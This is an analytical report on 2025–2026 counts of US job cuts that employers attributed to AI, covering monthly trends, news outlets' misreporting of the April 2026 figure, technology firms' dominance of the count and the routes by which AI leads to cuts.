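I calculated the September 2026 figure of 3,961 AI-attributed cuts by subtraction. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives 142,393 such cuts for January through November, including 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. That leaves 120,136 for the first nine months, of which Challenger had counted 116,175 by the end of August. The nine-month figure is 21% of the 573,195 total cuts in CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026). On the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026), in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*, also put AI's share at about 21%.

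The 21,490 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in April were the second-highest monthly count on record when Challenger, Gray & Christmas published the figure. The highest was the 31,039 in the firm's *October Challenger Report* (2025), until May 2026 set the current record. Employers had cited AI for only 16,989 cuts in 2023 and 2024 combined, so no month in those years could have matched April.

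### Leading the month and leading the year

AI was the most cited reason for job cuts each month from March through July. Its lead was widest in May, when economic conditions ranked second with 16,587 cuts (CME Group, 2026), less than half of AI's total. In June, AI led by only 1,559 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June Layoffs Cool to 45,849, Down 53% From May* (2026).

AI's run as the most cited reason ended in August, when it fell to fourth. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Layoffs Rise 58% to 52,881, Lowest August Since 2022* (2026) lists restructuring first with 16,173 cuts, followed by market and economic conditions with 15,260 and closings with 6,743. Market and economic conditions led in September, October and November. In November, employers cited them for 25,107 cuts, 4,115 more than they attributed to AI.

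In May, AI became the leading reason for job cuts so far that year. Blumenfeld reported 87,714 cuts attributed to AI, compared with 69,645 attributed to market and economic conditions. The AI figure had already passed its total for all of 2025. AI's lead grew to 22,638 cuts by the end of July, then fell to 10,840 in August. AI was still ahead at the end of September.

AI has probably lost that lead since. Employers attributed 105,335 cuts to market and economic conditions by the end of August and another 25,107 in November, a total of 130,442 without September and October. Another 11,952 cuts in those two months, or 14% of all cuts announced in them, would have put that total above AI's 142,393. Market and economic conditions were the top reason in both months, and in every other month since March the top reason has accounted for at least a quarter of all cuts. If they accounted for a quarter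 in September and October, their total would have reached about 152,000 by the end of November, nearly 10,000 more than AI's.

### Why the count jumps

AI-attributed cuts fell from 31,039 in October 2025 to 142 in December. Neither AI's capabilities nor employers' use of it changed that much in two months. The count mostly depends on which large employers announce cuts in a given month and how they explain them.

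Amazon laid off 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *AI and Cost-Cutting Lead to the Worst October Layoffs in 22 Years*. Challenger may have counted these layoffs under cost-cutting, the top reason that month, rather than AI. Since 14,000 is more than the AI count for any other month of 2025, how Challenger classified one company's layoffs could have determined whether the AI count for October was a record or merely high.

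The rebound in November 2026 may also be largely due to one company. Human Resources Director reported that Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for its product-supply cuts. Blumenfeld counted 15,790 cuts that month in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Most of these were probably Procter & Gamble's. If they all were, and all were attributed to AI, other employers accounted for only about 5,200 of November's AI-attributed cuts, not many more than in August or September.

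Procter & Gamble had been one of two companies behind a rise in consumer products cuts in August, when Ohio recorded 8,743 cuts. Employers nationwide cited AI for only 3,462 cuts that month, so Challenger probably attributed most of Procter & Gamble's to another reason. A company's cuts can therefore raise the AI count in one month but not in another, depending on how the company explains them.

AI's share of the total is less sensitive to the overall number of layoffs, but it can rise while AI-attributed cuts are falling. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026) reports that AI's share rose from 31% in June to 33% in July, even though AI-attributed cuts fell 22%, because cuts for all other reasons fell 29%. AI's share also rose in February, from 7% to 10%, while AI-attributed cuts fell 39% from January. In April, AI-attributed cuts rose 40%,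 but their share barely moved because other cuts rose almost as fast.

### The quiet months from August to October

Andy Challenger described August, September and October as "three quiet months" for AI. From July to August, AI-attributed cuts fell 68% even though total announced cuts rose 58%. AI's share of all cuts fell from 33% to 7%, partly because other cuts rose. If other cuts had stayed at their July level, AI's share in August would still have fallen to 13%.

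Technology companies, which had made most of the AI-attributed cuts until then, were still cutting jobs. They announced 10,799 cuts in September, up from 9,867 in July. But employers in all industries cited AI for only 3,961 cuts in September, down from 10,970 in July. So at least 63% of September's technology cuts must have had another stated reason.

The AI counts were probably low because technology companies were citing AI less often. They may have become more careful about mentioning it, as Andy Challenger had predicted in the July report, or their cuts may have had different causes. The monthly totals are consistent with both. Either way, the low counts are weak evidence that AI had stopped affecting jobs.

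### A rise or a cluster

The annual totals are the best evidence that AI-attributed cuts are rising.

| Year | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

The annual total of job cuts attributed to AI tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Even if employers cite AI for no cuts in December, the 2026 total will be 2.6 times 2025's. Some of this growth reflects companies' greater willingness to name AI.

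The annual totals don't show when the increase happened, and year-to-date comparisons can be misleading about its pace. Through August 2026, AI-attributed cuts were 11 times their level in the same months of 2025. Through October, they were only 2.5 times as high, because the 2025 total then included an unusually high October. From September through November, they were 41% lower than a year earlier, at 26,218 compared with 44,319.

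Grouping the months into quarters smooths out some of the jumps and gives a clearer picture.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | AI's share of all cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 17,375 | 2% |
| October to December 2025 | 37,461 | 14% |
| January to March 2026 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April to June 2026 | 74,098 | 33% |
| July to September 2026 | 18,393 | 14% |
| October and November 2026 | 22,257 | 19% |

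AI's share fell from near 33% back to its late-2025 level in the third quarter, which suggests that April did not begin a lasting rise. The lasting increase seems to have come in October 2025, six months before the April report. The federal cuts of early 2025 lowered AI's share too little to explain that increase.

April therefore seems to have been part of a cluster of announcements. Employers made 100,409 of the year's AI-attributed cuts between March and July, or 71% of the total through November. A single large announcement by one company could put AI first for one month, but not for five. In May, for example, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts, and financial technology companies also mentioned AI when announcing most of their 5,731 cuts. Many employers cited AI that spring, but far fewer did by late summer.

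The evidence for a cluster is good but not conclusive, because even the quarterly figures depend heavily on single months. October accounted for 83% of the AI-attributed cuts in the last quarter of 2025, and November for 94% of those in October and November 2026. Without those two months, there would be little sign of a higher level outside the spring and early summer of 2026. But insurers and consumer goods makers also cited AI in November, and if more industries do so regularly, the count will depend less on a few technology companies.

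AI remained the leading reason for three more months after the April report, but the number of cuts attributed to it kept rising for only one. The next year-over-year comparison will be especially unreliable, because it will compare December 2026 with December 2025, when only 142 cuts were attributed to AI. Even 1,420 cuts, fewer than in any earlier month of 2026 except October, would be a tenfold increase.

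## How news outlets reported the figure

Most of the coverage of the April report appeared on 7 and 8 May 2026. Most news outlets copied the press release's numbers correctly, but their statements about AI varied more. The release shows that employers cited AI for 26% of the job cuts they announced in April, more than any other reason, but it doesn't show what would have happened to those jobs without AI.

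### Cited, blamed or caused

HR Dive (2026), a trade publication for human resources staff, called AI "the leading reason cited for workforce reductions", which the release supports. The financial news service Sharecast News (2026) also wrote that employers had cited AI. The Hill's *Companies name AI as top reason for job cuts* (2026) attributed the reason to companies in its headline, which many readers will have seen without opening the article.

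Food Logistics' *Supply Chain Companies Cite AI as Main Reason for Job Cuts* (2026) correctly describes AI as a reason employers cited, but wrongly attributes the finding to supply chain companies. The 26% figure covers employers in every industry, so it can't show what supply chain companies cited.

Two outlets wrote that companies were blaming AI. The release supports The Independent's headline, *Companies blame AI for deep job cuts* (2026), in the sense that companies gave AI as a reason. But "blame" can also suggest that AI is an excuse. Fast Company made that suspicion plain in the subheading of *Layoffs are actually on the decline in 2026* (2026), which described companies as "blaming (what else?) artificial intelligence". The suspicion may be right, but Challenger's figures don't provide evidence either way.

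Other headlines presented AI as the cause of layoffs. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) calls AI "the leading reason companies cite" in its first sentence and "the top driver of layoffs" in its second, as if the two phrases meant the same thing. *U.S. Job Cuts Jump 38% in April as AI Drives More Layoffs* (2026), from the workplace news site Allwork.Space, similarly follows its headline with a subheading about the top reason "companies gave".

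eWeek's *Tech Companies Cut 33,000 Jobs in April Amid AI Spending Push* (2026) went the other way. Its headline avoids saying that AI caused anything, and its second paragraph says that companies cited AI. A few paragraphs later, under a subheading about "chief culprits", AI has become "the primary reason for recent layoffs". Employers gave some other reason, or none, for 74% of April's cuts.

McIntyre (2026), in *April Job Cuts Surge 38% On AI Downsizing*, attributed the increase since March to AI. This claim is stronger than saying AI was the leading reason for job cuts, and the figures don't support it, since buyouts added more to the total than AI did. McIntyre also warned that the count covers announced plans, unlike the payroll figures from the government and the payroll company ADP. eWeek didn't make that distinction and described the year's 49,135 AI-attributed cuts as "termination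 letters".

JBizNews' *Artificial Intelligence Named Top Driver of U.S. Job Cuts* (2026) used the boldest wording, opening by calling AI "the single largest reason American companies are eliminating jobs". AI was the most cited reason in April but not for the year so far, as the article acknowledged further down.

Outlets that wrote "cause" or "driver" were repeating the firm's own loose wording. In the April release, Blumenfeld called AI "the third-leading cause of layoff plans", and a month later put "AI drives May cuts to 97,006" in the headline. The full release also includes a table of employers' reasons, which people who see only a headline miss.

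Some outlets also confused the reasons employers gave with the firm's own comments. Allwork.Space wrote that many companies had cited tariffs, foreign competition and changing consumer behavior alongside AI. Those explanations came from Andy Challenger, and employers cited tariffs for almost none of April's cuts. CBS News reported that he said tariffs and the Iran war were driving layoffs, but he had said they were likely to lead to job losses at manufacturers.

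### The reports on unemployment claims

Reuters and Bloomberg News briefly mentioned the Challenger figures in stories about weekly unemployment claims, which the government published the same day. Claims had risen by 10,000 to 200,000, fewer than economists expected. The stories therefore presented the announced cuts alongside evidence that few people were losing their jobs.

The Reuters story, which the Miami Herald ran as *US jobless claims increase less than expected amid low layoffs* (2026), gave the April total and said that companies often cited AI, but did not give the number of cuts attributed to AI. It suggested that claims might be low because technology workers were probably receiving generous severance pay. It made one clear mistake, saying that technology companies accounted for "the bulk of the layoffs" so far in 2026, when their share was 28%, and only 40% even in April.

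Bloomberg's *U.S. Initial Jobless Claims Creep Up After Falling Near Decades Low* (Fanzeres, 2026) did not mention AI. It reported that technology cuts for the year were at a three-year high while private-sector announcements overall had fallen. The private-sector comparison usefully excluded the federal cuts that had inflated the 2025 total.

### The wrong total

CBS News gave the April total as 88,387 instead of 83,387. The error is easy to detect because the correct total must be consistent with several other published figures.

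| Published figure | Result with 83,387 | Result with 88,387 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of April cuts: 26% | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Increase from March to April: 38% | 37.6% | 45.8% |
| Total for January to April: 300,749 | 300,749 | 305,749 |
| Increase from April to May: 16% | 16.3% | 9.8% |

The CBS News story with the wrong total also included the 26% and the 38%, and a later version of the page still had the error. The May report still used 83,387 for April (last row), so the firm had not revised the figure.

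JBizNews repeated the wrong April total, 88,387, and probably took it from CBS News. Both articles include the same evidence from the economist Ed Yardeni and the same aside about Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares had jumped after it announced a move into AI, and neither was in Challenger's release. JBizNews printed the correct total for the year, 300,749, in the same sentence as the wrong April total. JBizNews' *US Job Cuts Rise 38% In April* (2026), published the same day, gives the correct April total.

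Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Tops U.S. Layoff Causes for Second Consecutive Month* (2026) also used the incorrect total of 88,387, but its writer calculated that AI's share of that total was 24.3%, not 26%. The article suggested that Challenger might exclude some categories of cuts from the calculation, and it advised readers to rely on the absolute figures and treat the percentage as unverified. The percentage was correct, and checking the total against Challenger's release would have revealed the error.

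The wrong total overstated April's cuts by 6% and slightly understated AI's share, but it did not change AI's rank. A reader who followed the advice from Tech Jacks Solutions would have distrusted Challenger's arithmetic because of a typing error that someone else made.

### Companies confused with cuts

FOX 10 Phoenix reported the correct total but wrote that "roughly 26% of companies cited AI as the reason for its layoffs". The 26% is a share of job cuts, not companies, and the firm's release gave it as "26% of total cuts". Fox stations in Orlando and Los Angeles ran the same story, including the error.

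The share of cuts attributed to AI can be very different from the share of companies citing it. If 100 employers announce 10,000 cuts, and only two large technology companies cite AI, for 1,300 cuts each, then AI accounts for 26% of the cuts but only 2% of the companies cite it. The actual share of companies was probably well below 26%, because a few large employers contribute so much to the count, but the firm doesn't publish how many employers cited each reason. Some viewers may also have taken the sentence to mean 26% of all American companies, most of which had announced no cuts.

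HR Dive reported on an unrelated ResumeBuilder.com survey, which forecast that 26% of companies will have laid off workers by the end of the year to fund AI. The 26% matches the Challenger figure only by coincidence.

### Periods and records

Sharecast News correctly reported that April's total was the third highest for any April since 2009. McIntyre called it the third-highest figure since 2009, and JBizNews called it the third-highest monthly reading, but the firm was comparing only Aprils. FOX 10 Phoenix repeated the firm's phrase but left out the two earlier Aprils that the firm had listed beside it, so readers couldn't tell what was being compared. The second JBizNews article limited the comparison to Aprils but added "outside the pandemic period", although April 2026 would have ranked second without April 2020.

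HR Dive, otherwise among the most careful outlets, wrote that chemical companies had announced 4,975 job cuts in April. That was their total for January through April, and they had announced nearly all of those cuts in January. The mistake matters because HR Dive cited the chemical industry as evidence that AI's effects had spread beyond technology. eWeek also mislabeled totals for January through April, calling them first-quarter figures.

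### What else readers learned

Readers needed a few other facts to judge the 26%. The table covers eight articles that reported AI's share of April's cuts.

| Outlet | AI ranked third for the year | Total cuts were down on 2025 | Employers gave the reasons | Doubts about AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Independent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| HR Dive | No | No | Yes | Yes |
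| eWeek | No | Yes, without a figure | Yes | Yes |
| FOX 10 Phoenix | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allwork.Space | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JBizNews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tech Jacks Solutions | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All eight outlets said somewhere that the reasons came from employers, even those whose headlines most strongly presented AI as the cause. Tech Jacks Solutions explained this best, though it gave the wrong total. It said that Challenger does not verify causes and that a company might cite AI to reframe an ordinary restructuring. Only JBizNews included all four facts, but its article also had the wrong total and the boldest opening.

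News outlets most often left out AI's rank among the reasons for the year's job cuts. CBS News reported that market and economic conditions led for the year, with 53,058 cuts, but did not say where AI ranked. HR Dive and Allwork.Space gave AI's 16% share of the year's cuts but not its rank. Trading Economics' *US Job Cuts Rise to 3-Month High* (2026), a short note for investors, did give the rank.

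Articles that reported the fall from 2025 were not always more accurate than those that left it out. FOX 10 Phoenix, Allwork.Space and JBizNews all said that cuts for the year were down by about 50%, but did not mention the federal cuts that explain most of the difference. JBizNews called the fall a "broad improvement". The market news site investingLive (2026) attributed much of the decline to DOGE in a single sentence.

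Business Report's *AI isn't crushing the labor market* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story, said that companies had announced roughly 300,000 layoffs, down 10%. The 10% is correct but differs from the firm's 50% because it covers only employers outside government. The count doesn't support the headline, because announced cuts can't show whether AI is destroying jobs or is harmless to the labor market.

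CBS News mentioned unnamed skeptics who questioned whether AI was "the sole cause" of job losses. This objection is weak because a cause can be important without being the only one. HR Dive quoted David Stout, chief executive of the AI startup webAI, who said that talk of replacing workers suited AI companies with enormous infrastructure costs. Stout also had a commercial interest, since he was promoting specialized AI as an alternative to giant models.

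eWeek and JBizNews both turned to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. JBizNews quoted him as saying that some companies blamed AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and that AI was also displacing some workers. eWeek reported only his doubts, so its readers would not have known that he thought some of the displacement was real.

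## Why technology companies dominate the count

Technology companies announced 33,361 job cuts in April 2026, 40% of the total. That was 14,641 more than in March, and the rise accounted for 64% of the month's overall increase. Blumenfeld put the technology total for January through April at 85,411, up 33% from the same months of 2025 and the most since 2023, when the total was 113,944. Most other industries were cutting less, and announced cuts outside technology and government fell 20%, from 256,148 to 203,919.

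Challenger's technology category is broad and seems to include Amazon, which announced 16,000 cuts in January. Only technology, transportation and health care had that many cuts that month.

### How much of the AI total is in technology

Technology companies probably made most of the AI-attributed cuts, but Challenger doesn't publish a table of reasons by industry. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *AI Causes Mass Layoffs in Technology, Transportation Markets* (2026), a summary of the March release, put technology's share of AI-attributed cuts since 2023 at 90%. That figure is plausible but unconfirmed, because it appears in neither version of the firm's March report. It would leave 9,947 AI-attributed cuts for all other industries over more than three years, and Dow's January cuts may account for nearly half of those. In July, Andy Challenger described AI-related cutting as "limited outside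 of the Tech sector", according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

April's totals alone don't show how many of the 21,490 AI-attributed cuts were in technology. Other industries announced 50,026 cuts, enough to include all of them. Even if technology companies made every AI-attributed cut, the other 11,871 technology cuts, or 36% of the industry's total, must have had a different reason. If technology's 90% share of AI-attributed cuts held in April, technology companies cited AI for about 19,300 cuts, 58% of their total.

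### The announcements behind April's total

Snap, Meta and Microsoft announced staff reductions in April, and Oracle began a large round of layoffs on March 31. *Organizational Changes at Snap* (Spiegel, 2026) reproduces the chief executive's note to employees. *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* (Wagner and Ford, 2026) quotes internal memos from both companies. The Next Web (2026) describes the emails Oracle sent to the people it dismissed.

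| Company | Date | Size | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | From 31 March | No total disclosed | A broader organizational change |
| Snap | 15 April | About 1,000 people; more than 300 open roles closed | "a clearer path to net-income profitability"; AI helps teams "reduce repetitive work" |
| Meta | 23 April | About 8,000 people; 6,000 open roles left unfilled | Efficiency, and "to offset the other investments we're making" |
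| Microsoft | 23 April | Buyout offers to about 8,750 people | "simplifying to support everyone" |

Only Snap named AI in these explanations, and its note put profitability first. Spiegel expected the changes to save more than $500 million a year. Meta's "other investments" almost certainly meant AI, given how much it was spending on data centers. OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo to NPR. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, gave much the same explanation on an earnings call six days later, according to HR Dive.

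### Who offered the buyouts

Microsoft's offer probably produced most of the 9,295 cuts that Challenger filed under voluntary severance and buyouts in April. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) cites a person familiar with the plan who said about 7% of US employees would be eligible. Microsoft had 125,000 US employees in June 2025, which gives the estimate of 8,750. State totals support the link, since Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters, had 9,646 cuts in April, compared with 1,281 in March and 2,214 in May. The April figure comes from subtracting the running total in the March report from the one in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2026 Challenger Report* (2026).

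Microsoft is a more likely source of the buyout figure than the government, because it made a documented buyout offer of about the right size. The jump in cuts in the District of Columbia suggests government employees, but the figure can't include both those 8,768 cuts and Microsoft's, which together would be almost twice as large. Challenger could have filed the government cuts under cost-cutting, which nearly doubled that month.

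The buyout figure must count offers rather than departures. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees* reported that Microsoft would notify eligible employees on 7 May, the day Challenger published its April count, and give them 30 days to respond. eWeek was therefore probably wrong to say that 9,295 people had accepted.

If the technology total includes Microsoft's 8,750 cuts, they make up about three quarters of the 11,871 technology cuts that can't have been attributed to AI. AI may still have influenced Microsoft's buyout offer. An outside commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) attributed the growing popularity of buyouts to AI and financial pressure.

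### Oracle, Dell and the AI label

Oracle may have supplied most of April's AI-attributed cuts. The clearest number it gave was in a notice of 491 layoffs in Washington state, reported in *Oracle initiates job cuts amid increased AI spending* (Pattanaik, 2026). The investment bank TD Cowen estimated 20,000 to 30,000 layoffs worldwide. But in Texas, where Oracle is based, employers announced 19,712 cuts in April, compared with 1,560 in January and February combined and 2,015 in May. At least one very large employer must have been responsible for the April jump, and Oracle is the obvious candidate.

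If Challenger counted more than 14,782 cuts at Oracle and attributed them all to one reason, that reason must have been AI, because no other reason had that many cuts. Without Oracle, AI would then have had fewer than 6,708 cuts, and closings would have ranked first. This is an inference from state totals, and Challenger may have counted fewer cuts at Oracle or divided them between reasons. But the inference fits the technology total of 33,361, since Oracle, Microsoft and Snap together would account for most of it.

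It is less clear that Challenger counted Meta's cuts in April. Meta and Snap are both based in California, but the state's total that month was 8,645, less than Meta's 8,000 cuts and Snap's 1,000 combined. Challenger may have assigned some of these cuts to other states, or counted Meta's in May, when Meta carried them out and California's total rose to 35,101.

A similar question arises for March, when Challenger probably attributed job cuts at Dell, also based in Texas, to AI. But the passage on headcount that CFO Dive (2026) quoted from Dell's annual filing cites "disciplined cost management" and limits on outside hiring, among other things, and does not mention AI. Dell's workforce fell from 108,000 to 97,000 in the year to 30 January, so the filing described a reduction that had already happened.

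AI's lead in both March and April may therefore have depended on one large company whose main explanation was not AI. Oracle and Dell may have cited AI elsewhere, and Challenger may have relied on those statements. The firm also seems to define AI-related cuts broadly. Andy Challenger told IT Brew (2026) that technology companies were attributing cuts to AI both when it replaced jobs and when they reduced staff in some functions to "move more towards AI". Under that definition, a company can cite AI for cutting a team even if no software has taken over the team's work.

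Employers attributed 7,624 job cuts to AI in January, so Challenger's AI count could not have included all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts that month. Amazon had cited a reorganization and, according to CFO Dive, had not specifically mentioned AI in its announcement.

### Possible explanations for the concentration

Technology companies could dominate the AI count because they cut more jobs than other employers, because they cite AI more readily, or both. They hired heavily during the pandemic, which would mainly affect how many jobs they cut. If their cuts were still a correction for that hiring, they should have peaked soon after the pandemic and then faded.

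Technology companies were announcing very large job cuts before AI became a common reason for them. They announced 113,944 in the first four months of 2023, while employers in all industries cited AI for only 4,247 in the whole year. Technology cuts fell to 64,118 in the same months of 2025.

Technology job cuts rose by a third in 2026, which is hard to attribute to over-hiring that had ended years earlier. Some companies may have delayed part of the cuts needed to reverse it, and Dell's limits on hiring look like ordinary cost control. eWeek concluded that the latest layoffs were "not only about correcting pandemic-era hiring", which seems right. Over-hiring helps explain why technology companies had jobs to cut, but it does not explain why they began citing AI.

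Coding is also unusually easy to automate. In March, Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said that roles were visibly being replaced at technology companies, "where AI can replace coding functions". If this is the main explanation, cuts should fall most heavily on programmers, and other employers with many programmers should cite AI too.

The evidence on who lost their jobs is mixed:

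- At Meta, engineering and product teams bore the brunt, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*. This fits, but engineers may simply be Meta's largest group of employees.
- At Snap, The Next Web reported that product and partnerships teams were hit hardest. Partnerships staff are not usually programmers.
- At Microsoft, employees qualified for a buyout if their age and years of service added up to at least 70, with exceptions for some senior and sales staff. A company that wanted to remove the jobs AI could do would hardly select people this way.

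The prediction about other employers has more support, because financial technology companies, which also depend on software, cited AI for most of their cuts in May. Coding tools may well have let technology companies manage with fewer engineers, but the April announcements are weak evidence that they did. A breakdown of the cuts by occupation would test the explanation much more directly, but Challenger does not publish one.

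The cost of data centers is the explanation closest to what Meta said. If it is right, the companies spending most on AI should cut payroll even where AI can't do the work, while continuing to hire for the projects they are funding. Meta fits well, since Li said it was still hiring in infrastructure and in monetization (making money from its products) while reducing staff elsewhere. Microsoft and Oracle were also spending heavily on data centers, though neither gave that as its reason. The biggest technology companies' combined capital spending was heading toward $725 billion for the year, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

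Snap fits less well, since its stated aim was to become profitable. Dell fits even less well because it sells servers to companies that build data centers and so benefits from their spending. The explanation seems strong for a few very large companies but can't cover the whole industry.

Many technology companies also sell AI, which gives them a commercial reason to say it lets them work with fewer people. If that motive drove the count, the companies with the most AI to sell should have been the most willing to cite it for job cuts, but in April they were not. Microsoft praised its employees' "urgency and pace" in its memo, and Oracle referred to an organizational change in its emails. Snap named AI more openly, although it makes most of its money from advertising.

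These were messages to employees, however. In July, Andy Challenger said that naming AI could win over investors while driving employees away. A company might therefore leave AI out of a memo to staff and emphasize it to shareholders. The April memos are only moderate evidence against the idea that technology companies cite AI mainly to advertise their products.

The cost of AI seems to explain more of the large announcements in April than automated coding does. Meta nearly said so itself, and Microsoft's selection rule is hard to reconcile with replacing particular jobs. The evidence is thinnest for Oracle, which is the most important case if it supplied most of the cuts attributed to AI.

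### Technology companies were also planning to hire

By the middle of 2026, technology companies had announced plans to hire more workers than any other industry. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) listed 14,761 planned hires at technology companies and 12,636 at automotive companies. Technology was already ahead in May, with 13,480 planned hires to automotive's 12,258 in that month's table, although the report's text named automotive companies as the leaders for the year.

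The lead came almost entirely from May, when technology companies planned 11,250 hires. They had planned only 2,230 in the first four months of the year, about half as many as in the same months a year earlier. One or two large employers could easily have produced that jump. By the end of July, the industry's total for the year was 17,231.

Through June, technology companies announced about nine cuts for every planned hire, compared with four in all other industries combined. eWeek suggested that companies were laying people off to hire for different roles. Meta's continued hiring in some areas supports this, but the industry planned too few hires for this to explain most of the cuts.

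### When other industries cited AI

Chemical companies were the first clear exception in 2026, but Dow's January announcement seems to explain most of that exception. Chemical companies announced only 101 cuts in April and 143 more from May through July, so AI-attributed cuts did not spread through the industry in those months.

The rise in financial technology was larger, but that industry is closely related to technology. Its companies provide financial services through software, and Challenger counts them separately from both banks and technology companies. They announced 5,731 cuts in May, after only 672 in the previous four months. A slightly wider definition of technology would have included them, and their cuts would no longer have been an exception to the sector's dominance. Traditional financial companies were slower to cite AI, although Visa's cuts in July show that the reason was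 spreading to payment companies.

Comparing the technology and AI totals gives the minimum number of AI-attributed cuts that other industries must have made each month.

| Month of 2026 | Technology cuts | AI-attributed cuts, all industries | Minimum outside technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 33,361 | 21,490 | 0 |
| May | 38,242 | 38,579 | 337 |
| June | 15,503 | 14,029 | 0 |
| July | 9,867 | 10,970 | 1,103 |
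| September | 10,799 | 3,961 | 0 |
| November | 6,949 | 20,992 | 14,043 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because technology companies also cut jobs for other reasons. In May, for example, financial technology alone must have had far more than 337 job cuts.

For November, by contrast, Blumenfeld reported 6,949 technology cuts, 44% fewer than a year earlier and only 9% of the month's total. Other industries must have made at least two thirds of the AI-attributed cuts, even if technology companies cited AI for all of theirs. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their most in any month since at least 2012. Insurers announced 5,711, their most in any month on record, including November 2008, during the financial crisis.

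In each industry, Human Resources Director named a large employer that had cited AI. Procter & Gamble cited it for job cuts in product supply, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor in its job cuts.

The explanations for technology's lead do not easily apply to these companies. Neither sells AI as its main business or builds data centers on a scale close to Meta's. Product-supply workers make and move goods rather than write software. AI may have become useful for more kinds of work, such as planning deliveries or handling insurance claims. But Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030 and also involves ordinary automation, so the announcement is poor evidence of what AI could already do in its factories.

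The November data also make the 90% figure less reliable as a description of 2026. The monthly minimums add up to 15,483 AI-attributed cuts outside technology, so technology accounted for at most 89% of the year's 142,393 AI-attributed cuts. Cuts at Dow and the financial technology companies must have lowered that share further. Technology still led in total cuts, with 178,450 through November, or 26% of the year's total. The AI-attributed cuts outside technology were concentrated in one month and a few employers.

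## Replacing jobs, automating tasks and paying for AI

In the April report, Blumenfeld quoted Andy Challenger as saying that technology companies often cited "AI spend and innovation" for their cuts. "Regardless of whether individual jobs are being replaced by AI," he added, "the money for those roles is." He left open whether software could do the work of the people who were leaving. The figure of 21,490 leaves it open too, because AI can lead to a job cut by at least four routes:

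- **Job replacement:** software does all the work of a position, so the employer eliminates it.
- **Task automation:** software does some of the work in many positions, and fewer people do the rest.
- **Budget reallocation:** the employer cuts payroll to pay for AI, whether or not AI does any of the work.
- **Anticipatory cuts:** the employer cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later.

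An employer can cut jobs for more than one AI-related reason at once. A software company might need fewer programmers because of coding tools and also want to spend their salaries on data centers. Replacing jobs and automating tasks require software that works now, but an employer can cut jobs to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do the work later, even if the software does nothing useful yet.

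### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists usually study automation task by task. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and a new technology may take over some of them, speed up others and leave the rest alone. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) traces this approach to papers that Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo published between 2011 and 2019. Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School gave Fortune (2025) an example from advertising. AI may write the marketing copy, but a writer or editor still has to enter the prompts and edit the results. The writer's job then involves less drafting and more checking.

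The number of jobs that remain depends on how many hours the software frees and how much work there is to do:

jobs needed = current jobs × (1 − share of hours automated) × (1 + growth in workload)

Suppose ten people answer customers' questions for a retailer, and software takes over 30% of their hours.

- If the workload stays the same, the retailer needs 10 × 0.7 = 7 people.
- If demand rises by 20%, it needs 10 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 8.4, or eight full-time employees and one part-time.
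- If it uses the freed time to give customers better answers, it keeps all ten.

The workload would have to grow by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43) before the retailer needed all ten people just to keep up.

In this example, the software does 30% of each person's work rather than anyone's whole job, and the retailer gets down to seven people by sharing out the remaining tasks. The software can make mistakes, and if checking its answers takes up a third of the hours it saves, the net saving is 20% and eight jobs remain.

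Andy Challenger described a real example of the ten-job outcome to Human Resources Director. A large company had built AI tools that answer employees' questions about the staff handbook and their benefits, and its human resources staff used the time this saved to talk longer with employees about their careers.

Now suppose the software does nothing for the retailer's team, and the retailer dismisses three of the ten to pay for AI in its warehouses. It also ends up with seven people, as does a retailer that dismisses three because it expects the software to be ready next year. Each could truthfully mention AI in its announcement, and Challenger's firm would then count its three cuts under AI. But without working software, the seven people left have to do the work of ten, which is 43% more each, unless the retailer leaves some of it undone.

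| Why three of the ten jobs went | Who does the work afterwards | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| Software can do three whole positions | Software | The positions stay closed |
| Software does 30% of everyone's hours | Software and the remaining seven | The retailer hires again only if the workload grows |
| The retailer wanted the money for AI | The remaining seven, or nobody | Overtime, longer waits or outside contractors |
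| The retailer expects AI to do the work | The remaining seven, until the software is ready | Rehiring if the software disappoints |

*Human Resources Director* suggested that if an employer can't name the work its plan redesigns, the plan looks much like cost-cutting. That is a sensible first check, but an employer can name the work and still be wrong about whether software can do it.

### Few clear cases of job replacement

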